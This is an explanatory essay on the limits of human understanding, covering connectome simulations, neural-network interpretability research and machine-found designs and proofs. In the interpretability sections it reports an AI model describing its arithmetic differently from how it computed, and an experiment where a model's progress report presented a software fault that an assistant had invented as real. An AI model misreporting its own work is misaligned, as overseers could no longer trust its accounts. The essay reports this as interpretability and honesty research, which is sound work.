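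Progress has been slow partly because a wiring diagram leaves out a great deal. It doesn't show the strength of each connection, and neurons also influence each other through chemicals that travel outside the usual connections. Biologists have been filling these gaps with maps of which genes each cell uses, which chemical signals it sends and receives, and when it is active. *CeDNe* (2025) describes the lack of a framework for combining these maps and offers software intended to provide one.

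The worm therefore isn't really a case of complete access. Nobody can yet simulate it accurately across its normal range of behaviour, so forty years of difficulty in understanding it are not evidence that people can simulate a system they cannot understand. They do show that a system with very few parts can be hard to understand when each part is a living cell.

### The brain of a fly

In 2024 the FlyWire research consortium completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The diagram covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) calls it a connectome, the usual word for a map of a whole nervous system, but acknowledges that one could reasonably insist that a connectome include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

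Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map into a simulation. Each of its roughly 127,000 neurons has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Firing pushes the voltage of every neuron it connects to up or down. The size of the push depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons, and its direction depends on which chemical the firing neuron probably releases. With the simulation's values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at the same moment. Shiu and colleagues took all these values from earlier work except the size of the push from a single synapse.

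This is a very crude picture of a neuron, but it works surprisingly well. When the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, it fired in only one run out of a hundred, so the detailed wiring must carry much of the information.

They also compared the simulation with living flies that they had altered so that light would switch on chosen neurons. The simulation predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no such effect, only 4 had one. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. This is less impressive than it looks, because answering "no" every time would have been right about 92, though it would have missed all 14 types that have the effect.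 Across all 164 predictions that they could check, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. Without these 106 types, the figure was 84 per cent.

Sometimes the simulation led to a short explanation that is easy to follow. One group of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae has 78 synapses onto a neuron that can trigger grooming, so one would expect the group to activate it. The simulation predicted that the group would barely do so, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Shiu and colleagues then found three neurons that seem to receive signals from the group and inhibit the grooming neuron. When they silenced those three in the simulation, the group activated the grooming neuron. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly.

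They learned more from silencing neurons than Jonas and Kording learned from disabling transistors, probably because they asked about one well-defined behaviour whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew. Other researchers have done something similar with a simulation of the fly's nerve cord. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes how they used the simulation to identify just three neurons that can generate the rhythm of walking. The simulation also suggested that another, untested neuron would produce rhythmic leg movements, and an experiment confirmed this.

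These successes cover a small part of what a fly does. Shiu and colleagues' simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. This may explain why the simulation wrongly predicted that activating one type of inhibitory neuron would not cause feeding. The simulation also leaves out hunger and many slower chemical signals. Kyllmann and Keesey call the wiring diagram necessary but not sufficient. They cite a simulation of the fly's visual system that worked only after researchers tuned its other values to a task.

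A simulation can also look realistic without working the way the real system does. In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum post from the same month, the program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons in Shiu and colleagues' simulation every 15 milliseconds of simulated time and turned it into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". A separate program that could already make the body walk and groom then carried out the command. The post points out that a simple script could have replaced the simulated brain and produced much the same video. Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

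Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team replied by posting another virtual animal. They connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the network to control it. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the worm network could control the fly's body. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a simulation reproduces the causes of an animal's behaviour, and explaining how the simulation works might not explain the animal at all.

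### Short training code and long results

Artificial neural networks avoid this problem, because the program that people run is the thing they want to understand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights gradually to improve the network's answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the network exactly, record everything inside it and change any part.

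Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code to define and train a network to recognise objects can take fewer than 100 lines, and that students can learn to understand it. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. They suspect that in many cases no compact description of the trained network exists.

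Lillicrap and Kording compare two board games. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but they say three rules are enough to play without ever losing. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, although people have long written instruction books about it. Lillicrap and Kording think the useful rules of Go have a long tail, so a player who had learned any small number of them would still gain a lot from learning the rest. If so, a player who followed a summary of a good Go network would play badly unless the summary was very long.

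Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that much of what a network learns comes from the world, which is full of particular facts. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and none of this follows from a general principle. People know such facts about roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers trying to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the smaller networks were not understandable.

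AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Anyone with the training code and the random numbers it used could in principle run the training again and get the same weights. The weights therefore have a short description, and their Kolmogorov complexity is low however many of them there are. But producing the weights from that description takes a huge amount of computation, so the network is probably what Charles Bennett calls deep, rather than incompressible. People lack an account of Go that is both short and quick to use.

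If a network learned from photographs, a complete description of this kind would have to include them, so Lillicrap and Kording's claim is more plausible for that network. But a person can understand a network without reproducing every weight, just as they can understand a gas without knowing the position of every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the parts of a brain, unlike those of a gas, differ from one another and have long memories. This makes a short account less likely but doesn't rule one out.

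"What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) recommends that neuroscientists study how brains learn rather than what they have learned. For an artificial network, this means studying the training code, which is useful because it lets people build and improve other networks. It wouldn't help a doctor who needs to know whether a dose recommended by a trained network is safe, since the same code could have produced many different dosing programs.

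Lillicrap and Kording accept that somebody may eventually find a good way to describe trained networks. They suggest testing such a description by whether people could use it to write a network's program directly, without training it. They also suggest that researchers might look for a proof that no such description is possible, or that only a superhuman being could understand such networks.

### A network that does clock arithmetic

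At least one small network seems to pass Lillicrap and Kording's test. Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues described it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out, from a network's internal activity and weights, the steps it uses to produce its answers.

They trained the network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. The training data contained the answers for 30 per cent of the possible pairs. At first the network memorised those answers and got the other pairs wrong. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all of them right. Nobody had programmed it with a method for doing the sum, and its more than 200,000 weights looked like a jumble.

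Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, which the network does approximately by using formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

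Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Suppose the numbers are 100 and 50, which add up to 150 and leave a remainder of 37. For c = 37, the angle is w times 113, which is exactly k turns, so the score is 1. But if k is 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because its angle is 14 × 105/113 turns, which is very close to 13. With a single value of k, a small error could therefore lead to the wrong answer. The network they studied most closely used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding the five scores with equal weight gives 5 for 37 and only about 1.4 for 45.

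To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's activity. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they removed the parts that matched these five values, but it did slightly better when they removed the parts that matched other values. Someone who has followed the explanation could also write down weights for a network that works this way, without training it.

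This is a counterexample to the idea that trained weights are always beyond understanding. It also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to how short a useful account can be. The 100,000 numbers left in the shrunken image networks might still have a simpler description that nobody has found.

However, clock arithmetic has a short rule that people already knew, and the researchers could use existing mathematics of waves and angles. A network that recognises faces or writes legal letters might have no such rule. Even for clock arithmetic, an account of one network may not apply to another. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that some networks trained on the same kind of sum use a noticeably different method.

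### Tracing the steps of a language model

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, are a much harder test. They are enormous, and a single unit inside one often responds to many unrelated things. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to describe a language model's activity using millions of "features", which are each active only occasionally and are easier to label than single units. They then traced which features influenced which others, one request at a time, and drew the result as a diagram.

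One example is the sum 36 + 59. On one path, the model estimated that the answer was around 92. On another, it calculated that the last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual method of carrying the one. The diagram therefore revealed more about the calculation than the model's explanation did.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the requests they tried. This figure is rough because they chose the requests and judged which results were satisfying. Even the successful diagrams captured only part of what was going on, and a diagram for a request of a few dozen words could take a person hours to interpret.

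Explaining each request with a diagram is also different from explaining the model as a whole. If every new request needed a new diagram, the full account would be as long as the list of everything anyone might ask. The middle claim would then be true of the model, even though each answer could be explained separately. A short account would require the same mechanisms to recur across requests, so that someone who had learned them could predict the model's behaviour in new cases. Some mechanisms do recur, but nobody knows how much of the behaviour they cover.

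### Which words a model is ready to use

More recent work has come closer to a general description, though of only part of the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the state at one layer affects the state at the last layer, both at the same point in the text and later on. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts, which gives a large table of numbers for each layer:

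J = average of ∂(last state)/∂(state at this layer).

The Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table like J, multiplies a state by J and then applies the model's own method for turning its last state into words. This produces a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model use sooner or later.

In one experiment, researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. From earlier to later layers, the lens's top words included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied sentence. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and its answer was soccer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the answer changed to rugby. The lens had therefore found something that affects the answer and doesn't merely accompany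 it.

At any moment only about 25 of these word patterns are clearly active, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed most of this small part of the state, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that need an unstated intermediate step. But it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

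The other 90 per cent is not necessarily beyond understanding, because variation doesn't measure importance or difficulty, and much of it seems to deal with grammar and similar routine tasks. The words themselves are far from an explanation. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, a person can guess that the model is counting a spider's legs, but the list doesn't show how the three ideas are connected or how the model gets from one to another.

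The lens is also limited as a test of the middle claim, because it can return only entries in the model's vocabulary, most of which are words or parts of words that people already use. It can't show directly that the model has a concept that people have no name for. At some points, Gurnee and colleagues could make no sense of the top entries. Nobody can yet tell whether these entries come from noise in the method, from ideas that take several words to express, or from something meaningful that the researchers failed to recognise. Only the last would support the idea that models contain concepts foreign to people.

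The lens has helped researchers alter a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a short ethical reflection if someone interrupted its work and asked for one. They then tested it without asking for a reflection. In 27 test cases, an assistant looking for software faults had invented one, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the fault as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. The lens showed that words such as "ethical" and "truth" were more active after the training. When the researchers suppressed 176 patterns for words of this kind, the average rose back to 0.22, while the same change made no difference to the original model. In a second test of honesty, suppressing such patterns undid only part of the improvement.

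These results partly meet the working definition of understanding. The researchers could predict what the training would change inside the model, and could mostly reverse its effect in one of the two tests. They could not predict which tasks would depend on the word patterns, and the lens produced little but noise in about the first third of the layers. Most of this work comes from a company studying its own models, whose weights are not public. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the technique, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

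### Doubts about interpretability

The microprocessor study showed that a method can find convincing patterns without revealing how a system works, and the same concern applies to neural networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a popular method for finding features to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A feature that is easy to label may therefore reflect the input text more than the model. Features from trained models can still be meaningful, especially where researchers have changed them and seen the expected effect.

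Features can also be less useful than they look. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that features from this method were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give the method less priority. Later that year the team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to using whatever helps with practical problems. The decision reflects slow progress on the more ambitious work, but the team had only a few years' experience to judge from.

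Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a huge model is a complex system, like a brain or an economy, and that its workings may be impossible to compress into something a person can grasp. They would prefer to study larger patterns in its activity, which assumes that a coarser description will capture what people care about. Like Lillicrap and Kording, who hold a similar view, they give reasons to expect that no short account exists but do not prove it.

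Another approach is to change the networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could isolate a small group of units and follow what each one did. These models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not kept them understandable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the leading language models have. A hospital could reasonably choose a somewhat less accurate dosing program of this kind, provided its doctors could tell when it was about to go wrong.

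## Have people come to understand answers and designs that machines found?

A neural network is hard to explain partly because people want to know what it will do with every possible input. A single machine-made object, such as a circuit, a chess plan or a proof, should be easier to explain, because people can test whether it works and then study it for as long as they like. Chess players, mathematicians and engineers have been doing this for about fifty years, with very mixed results.

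### Designs that people understood later

In the 1970s a program at Bell Labs solved the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. It started from decided positions and worked backwards a move at a time until it had the best move in every position. Chess books treated the ending as a win for the queen, but Walter Browne, then the United States champion, failed to win it against the program within the fifty moves that the rules allow. The program repeatedly used defences that players had dismissed, such as moving the rook away from its own king. Browne studied the ending and tried again, this time capturing the rook on exactly the fiftieth move. He had learned to win the ending, but not as quickly as the program, which could always do it in 31 moves or fewer.

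The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues learned a design principle from a computer program's output. In late 2013, as Scientific American recounts, they spent weeks at blackboards trying to design an experiment that would put three photons into a particular shared quantum state, and failed every time. Krenn then wrote a program that combined optical parts at random and calculated what each combination would do, and it found a layout that worked. Another of its layouts produced shared states in a way the team did not recognise. They eventually worked out that photons can become linked if nothing could reveal which crystal they came from, and they have since used this principle to design experiments by hand.

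Krenn later turned to gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States send laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long, at right angles to each other. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes the light that comes out. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a search for better layouts. The search began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that had up to 187 adjustable settings in its smallest version. Making a mirror fully transparent is the same as removing it, so a program can turn the grid into many different detectors by changing only the settings.

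The program started from thousands of grids, most of them random, and adjusted each one to improve its sensitivity in a simulation. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found more than 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even when the researchers had first tuned Voyager for the same task. The best were several times as sensitive at some frequencies. These results all come from simulations, and a real detector would face further sources of noise.

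Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the layouts were "really not comprehensible by people", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. He and his colleagues needed months to understand them.

They did it mostly by removing things. They set each mirror to fully transparent or fully reflective, and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly dropped. They also cut out stretches that carried almost no signal, and replaced complicated groups of mirrors with single mirrors that had the same effect. In one design, this left two arms, two weak lasers that shone in from the far ends, and an extra three-kilometre path for the light on its way out.

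Physicists could recognise what the extra path was for. Light pushes on the mirrors it hits, so random flickers in its brightness move the mirrors slightly and add noise. The path lets the detector read the outgoing light in a way that cancels much of this noise at low frequencies. Physicists had already proposed a similar method, but the program's version also sends a little of the light back into the arms, which further improves the sensitivity around one frequency.

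Krenn and colleagues used the simulation to test their explanation of a design aimed at exploding stars. They suspected that the pressure of light on a pair of ten-gram mirrors was amplifying the signal. When they made all the mirrors infinitely heavy, so that light could no longer move them, the amplification disappeared. With light pressure, the signal was about a thousand times stronger, while the noise grew only a little.

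Studying the designs also exposed faults that the program could not detect. The search had left out noise from the heat of the mirrors, which would have been far too high in the simplified designs with very short light paths, so the researchers set a minimum length and optimised the designs again. Earlier, when they measured sensitivity at too few frequencies, the program had produced useless detectors that worked only at those frequencies.

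### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a process modelled on natural selection to design a circuit for telling apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. The circuit had to give a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and its components reacted about a hundred thousand times too fast to time the tones by themselves.

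In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used strings of 1,800 zeros and ones to configure 100 cells in one corner of a programmable chip. He began with 50 random strings, loaded each into a real chip and scored its output. He made each new set of 50 by copying, mixing and slightly altering the better strings from the last. After about 4,100 rounds, over two or three weeks, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

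Thompson froze cells at constant values to find which ones affected the output, and only 32 did. Several of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he froze them. The circuit also made mistakes when the chip became much hotter or colder than it had been during the experiment. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

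He later analysed the circuit with a colleague. They found that it does nothing while the input is high, but responds correctly to how long the input was high within 200 billionths of a second after it drops. They could explain how most of the circuit turns a small difference in its starting state into a steady output. The cells that had seemed unconnected slightly change the delays in neighbouring wires whose timing matters. But they never found out what physically stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was that electric charge builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip.

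They still answered a question an engineer would care about, whether the circuit might suddenly start to misbehave after working for months. This is very unlikely, because every high part of the input resets the circuit to the same state.

Thompson's circuit is poor evidence for the middle claim, though people sometimes cite it as a machine-made design that nobody can understand. His simulation of the circuit never reproduced its behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. People can therefore run the circuit but not simulate it. They also seem to be missing only one fact about the silicon, which someone with better instruments might find.

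Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that many of the oscillator circuits Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved were also difficult for them to understand. They did solve the strangest case, a circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal by itself but was picking up radio waves from nearby computers and passing them on.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then to teach them to top players.

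The researchers represented an idea as a direction in the long list of numbers that describes the network's internal state. To find one, they compared a plan AlphaZero chose with one it rejected, and looked for a direction, involving as few of the numbers as possible, in which positions from the chosen plan scored higher. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another network could learn it from examples.

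Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings above 2700, a level only a few dozen players in the world reach. They first solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, with four puzzles for each. Then they saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new ones based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. These percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the gains were five, three, two and one puzzles. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

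In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black will want to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats, and the pawn's advance has left Black's king less safe. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, but after seeing the analysis could explain why the detour was better. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this idea before the lesson, and solved two of the four new ones after it.

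The lesson did not always work. For another idea, about gaining space on the board instead of winning back a lost pawn, a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Every player received the lesson, so we can't rule out that the later puzzles were easier, or that the players just got used to choosing the sort of move a computer would make. The ideas are also hard to state. Schut and colleagues describe the first one as a mixture of improving one's own pieces and restricting the opponent's, which would fit many chess plans. The players may have learned to recognise the idea without anyone being able to define it.

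The experiment also can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that people could never learn. The researchers looked only for ideas that take the simple form of a direction, and they threw out any direction that another network failed to learn from examples.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They supposed that some maps need five, and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly two thousand particular arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced by something smaller without making four colours enough for the map. That would give a smaller map that also needs five, which is a contradiction.

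Many mathematicians disliked the first proof of the four-colour theorem because nobody could check it by hand. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list of arrangements to 633, and by 2005 Georges Gonthier had verified the whole argument with Coq, the program that later checked the five-state Busy Beaver result. These changes made the theorem more certain but did not make the long list of cases much easier to understand. Mathematicians can explain the plan of the proof in a few minutes, but they can explain why all 633 cases work out only by going through them.

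### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists have known since the 1960s that the order of the amino acids largely determines the shape, but for about fifty years they could not reliably calculate the shape from the order. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, another Google DeepMind system, mostly solved this problem. A regular competition tested it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the chain was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

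People partly understand why AlphaFold works. It compares a protein with related proteins from other species. If a change at one place in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two places probably touch, and enough of these contacts determine the shape. Biologists used this idea before AlphaFold. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could also distinguish accurate shapes from inaccurate ones without any related proteins, which suggests that it has learned something about the physics of folding.

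AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Physicists had outlined an explanation long before AlphaFold. Most small steps towards the right shape also lower the chain's energy, so it doesn't try shapes at random. AlphaFold added little to this explanation, and biologists can now predict the shapes of far more proteins than they can explain. AlphaFold has also been unreliable at predicting how changing a single amino acid affects the shape, which a doctor might want to know about a patient's mutation.

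### Answers that nobody has explained so far

In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed tables for chess endings with up to seven pieces, using the same backward method as the Bell Labs program. The longest forced checkmate in these tables takes 549 moves. Strong players can see no purpose in most of the moves in such wins. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a win of more than 200 moves from an earlier table, and wrote that a grandmaster would do no better at such an ending than someone who had learned chess the day before.

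The tables take up about 140 terabytes, but a short program that contains the rules of chess can generate all of them if it runs for long enough. This makes them deep in Bennett's sense, unlike a table of coin flips, and they may contain patterns that people could learn. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn studied tables for smaller endings and wrote several books of advice based on what he found. Nobody seems to have done this for the 549-move win. Doing so would have little practical use, because the fifty-move rule would make the game a draw.

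There may be less to find in a mathematical result from 2016. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The number 7,825 is the largest in several such triples, including

625² + 7,800² = 7,825² and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825².

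If 625 and 7,800 are both red, and 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. The proof shows that every successful colouring of the smaller numbers rules out both colours for 7,825 in a similar way.

There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce these to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer worked through in two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. People can see roughly why the colouring gets harder, since larger sets of numbers contain more triples per number. But there may be no reason why it fails at 7,825 and not at 8,000 apart from the cases themselves, in which case there is no further explanation to find.

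A radio chip is more useful than either of these and closer to the subject of the middle claim. In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, described a way to design the metal patterns that guide high-frequency signals on a chip. They divided the metal into small squares, each either present or absent. They trained a neural network to predict how any pattern would affect the signals, then searched for patterns with the properties they wanted. They built and tested some of the chips, which worked.

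The results look like random blotches. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. Engineers know the equations that govern the signals and can simulate any of the patterns accurately, but they have no way to look at one and see why it works. However, the project aimed to produce good chips quickly, and it isn't clear whether anyone has tried to simplify the patterns piece by piece, as the physicists did with the gravitational-wave detectors.

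### Proofs that computers can check and people can hardly read

Some recent cases come from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each. The problem asks whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations for a viscous fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's proof gives an example that does. The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* reports that the example includes an outside force acting on the fluid, and that it was not yet clear whether the proof would qualify for the prize.

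About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page manuscript. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the Lean version passes the check and mathematicians generally accept the proof as correct.

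They have learned very little from it, though. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how the ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

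It is too early to conclude that the proof contains ideas beyond human reach. NPR published these comments only two weeks after the announcement, and mathematicians had also been getting close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on one with AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI had learned about their approach, although the company denies using their work. He published their preliminary results in a hurry and said that the introduction contains all the key ideas. If the two proofs turn out to be similar, much of the difficulty with OpenAI's manuscript will have come from bad writing.

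On 6 October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by the most expensive version of ChatGPT. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release but had not endorsed the results.

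A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that point. A successful check in Lean is strong evidence that the reasoning is correct, but it can't show that a result is new or important. A person also still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

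Nobody yet knows how many of these manuscripts people will come to understand. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups of results and says it will fund workshops on understanding major results by AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. People also edited one of the most important manuscripts to make it more readable. But explaining the results takes much longer than proving them. If models can produce hundreds of results in the time a mathematician needs to understand one, most of them may stay unexplained simply because nobody has time to read them.

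### How much does it prove that nobody understands something?

Before treating an unexplained answer as evidence of a limit on human understanding, we should ask how hard anyone has tried to explain it. Adhikari's team knew as much as anyone about gravitational-wave detectors and still needed months to make sense of the new designs. If they had given up after two weeks, people might now cite those designs as beyond human understanding.

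The four-colour theorem is better evidence because it is famous and mathematicians have had decades to look for a shorter proof. Logicians also know that, for any fixed set of axioms, some short statements have only proofs that are far longer than anyone could read. If a formula could give a limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, a program could find out whether a statement was provable by searching through all the proofs up to that limit. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no such program can exist, so there is no such formula.

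This comes close to showing that the middle claim is true in mathematics, but there are two gaps. We can't tell from the argument whether the four-colour theorem, or any other theorem people care about, is one of these statements. Adding a new axiom can also make some very long proofs short, so a mathematician who found a convincing new principle might understand statements that had seemed impossible to understand.

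The successes are also a biased sample. Krenn and colleagues explained in detail three of their more than fifty detectors. Schut and colleagues taught only ideas that had already passed a test of teachability. Researchers pick the cases that look most promising and are less likely to write a paper about a design they failed to understand.

### Separable parts

People usually understand a machine by dividing it into parts and working out what each one does. Thompson points out that engineers have to design machines this way, because nobody could keep track of every electrical effect in a chip at once. They build the chip from parts they can understand separately and limit how those parts affect each other. A process that only scores the finished circuit does not need or favour such parts, so Thompson was not surprised that his circuit lacked them.

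Selecting designs for performance alone seems to produce tangled ones, at least in small experiments. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simple logic circuits in a simulation. When the task stayed the same, the circuits usually weren't divided into clear parts, and even a population that started with divided circuits soon lost the divisions. There are probably many more tangled circuits than tidy ones that do the same job, so a search is more likely to find a tangled one.

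The result changed when Kashtan and Alon switched the task every 20 generations between two with the same sub-tasks. The circuits then developed a separate part for each sub-task, because they could adapt to the switch by changing only how the parts were connected. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson also got separate parts by penalising every connection in a simulated network. Living things face both pressures, since their surroundings change and nerve fibres use energy. This may help explain why they have separable units such as organs.

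Krenn and colleagues similarly simplified their detectors by having the program remove any element that made no difference to the sensitivity. The layout they found least intuitive was meant to observe the aftermath of colliding neutron stars. To get a version of it that they could explain, they also had to remove elements that did help, which halved the detector's sensitivity.

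## Is there a limit to what human minds can grasp?

The physicists who simplified the gravitational-wave detectors had months, a good simulator and years of training. Whenever people fail to understand something, they might have succeeded with more time, a better simulator and more training. The strong claim is that humans could not understand some behaviour however much of these they had.

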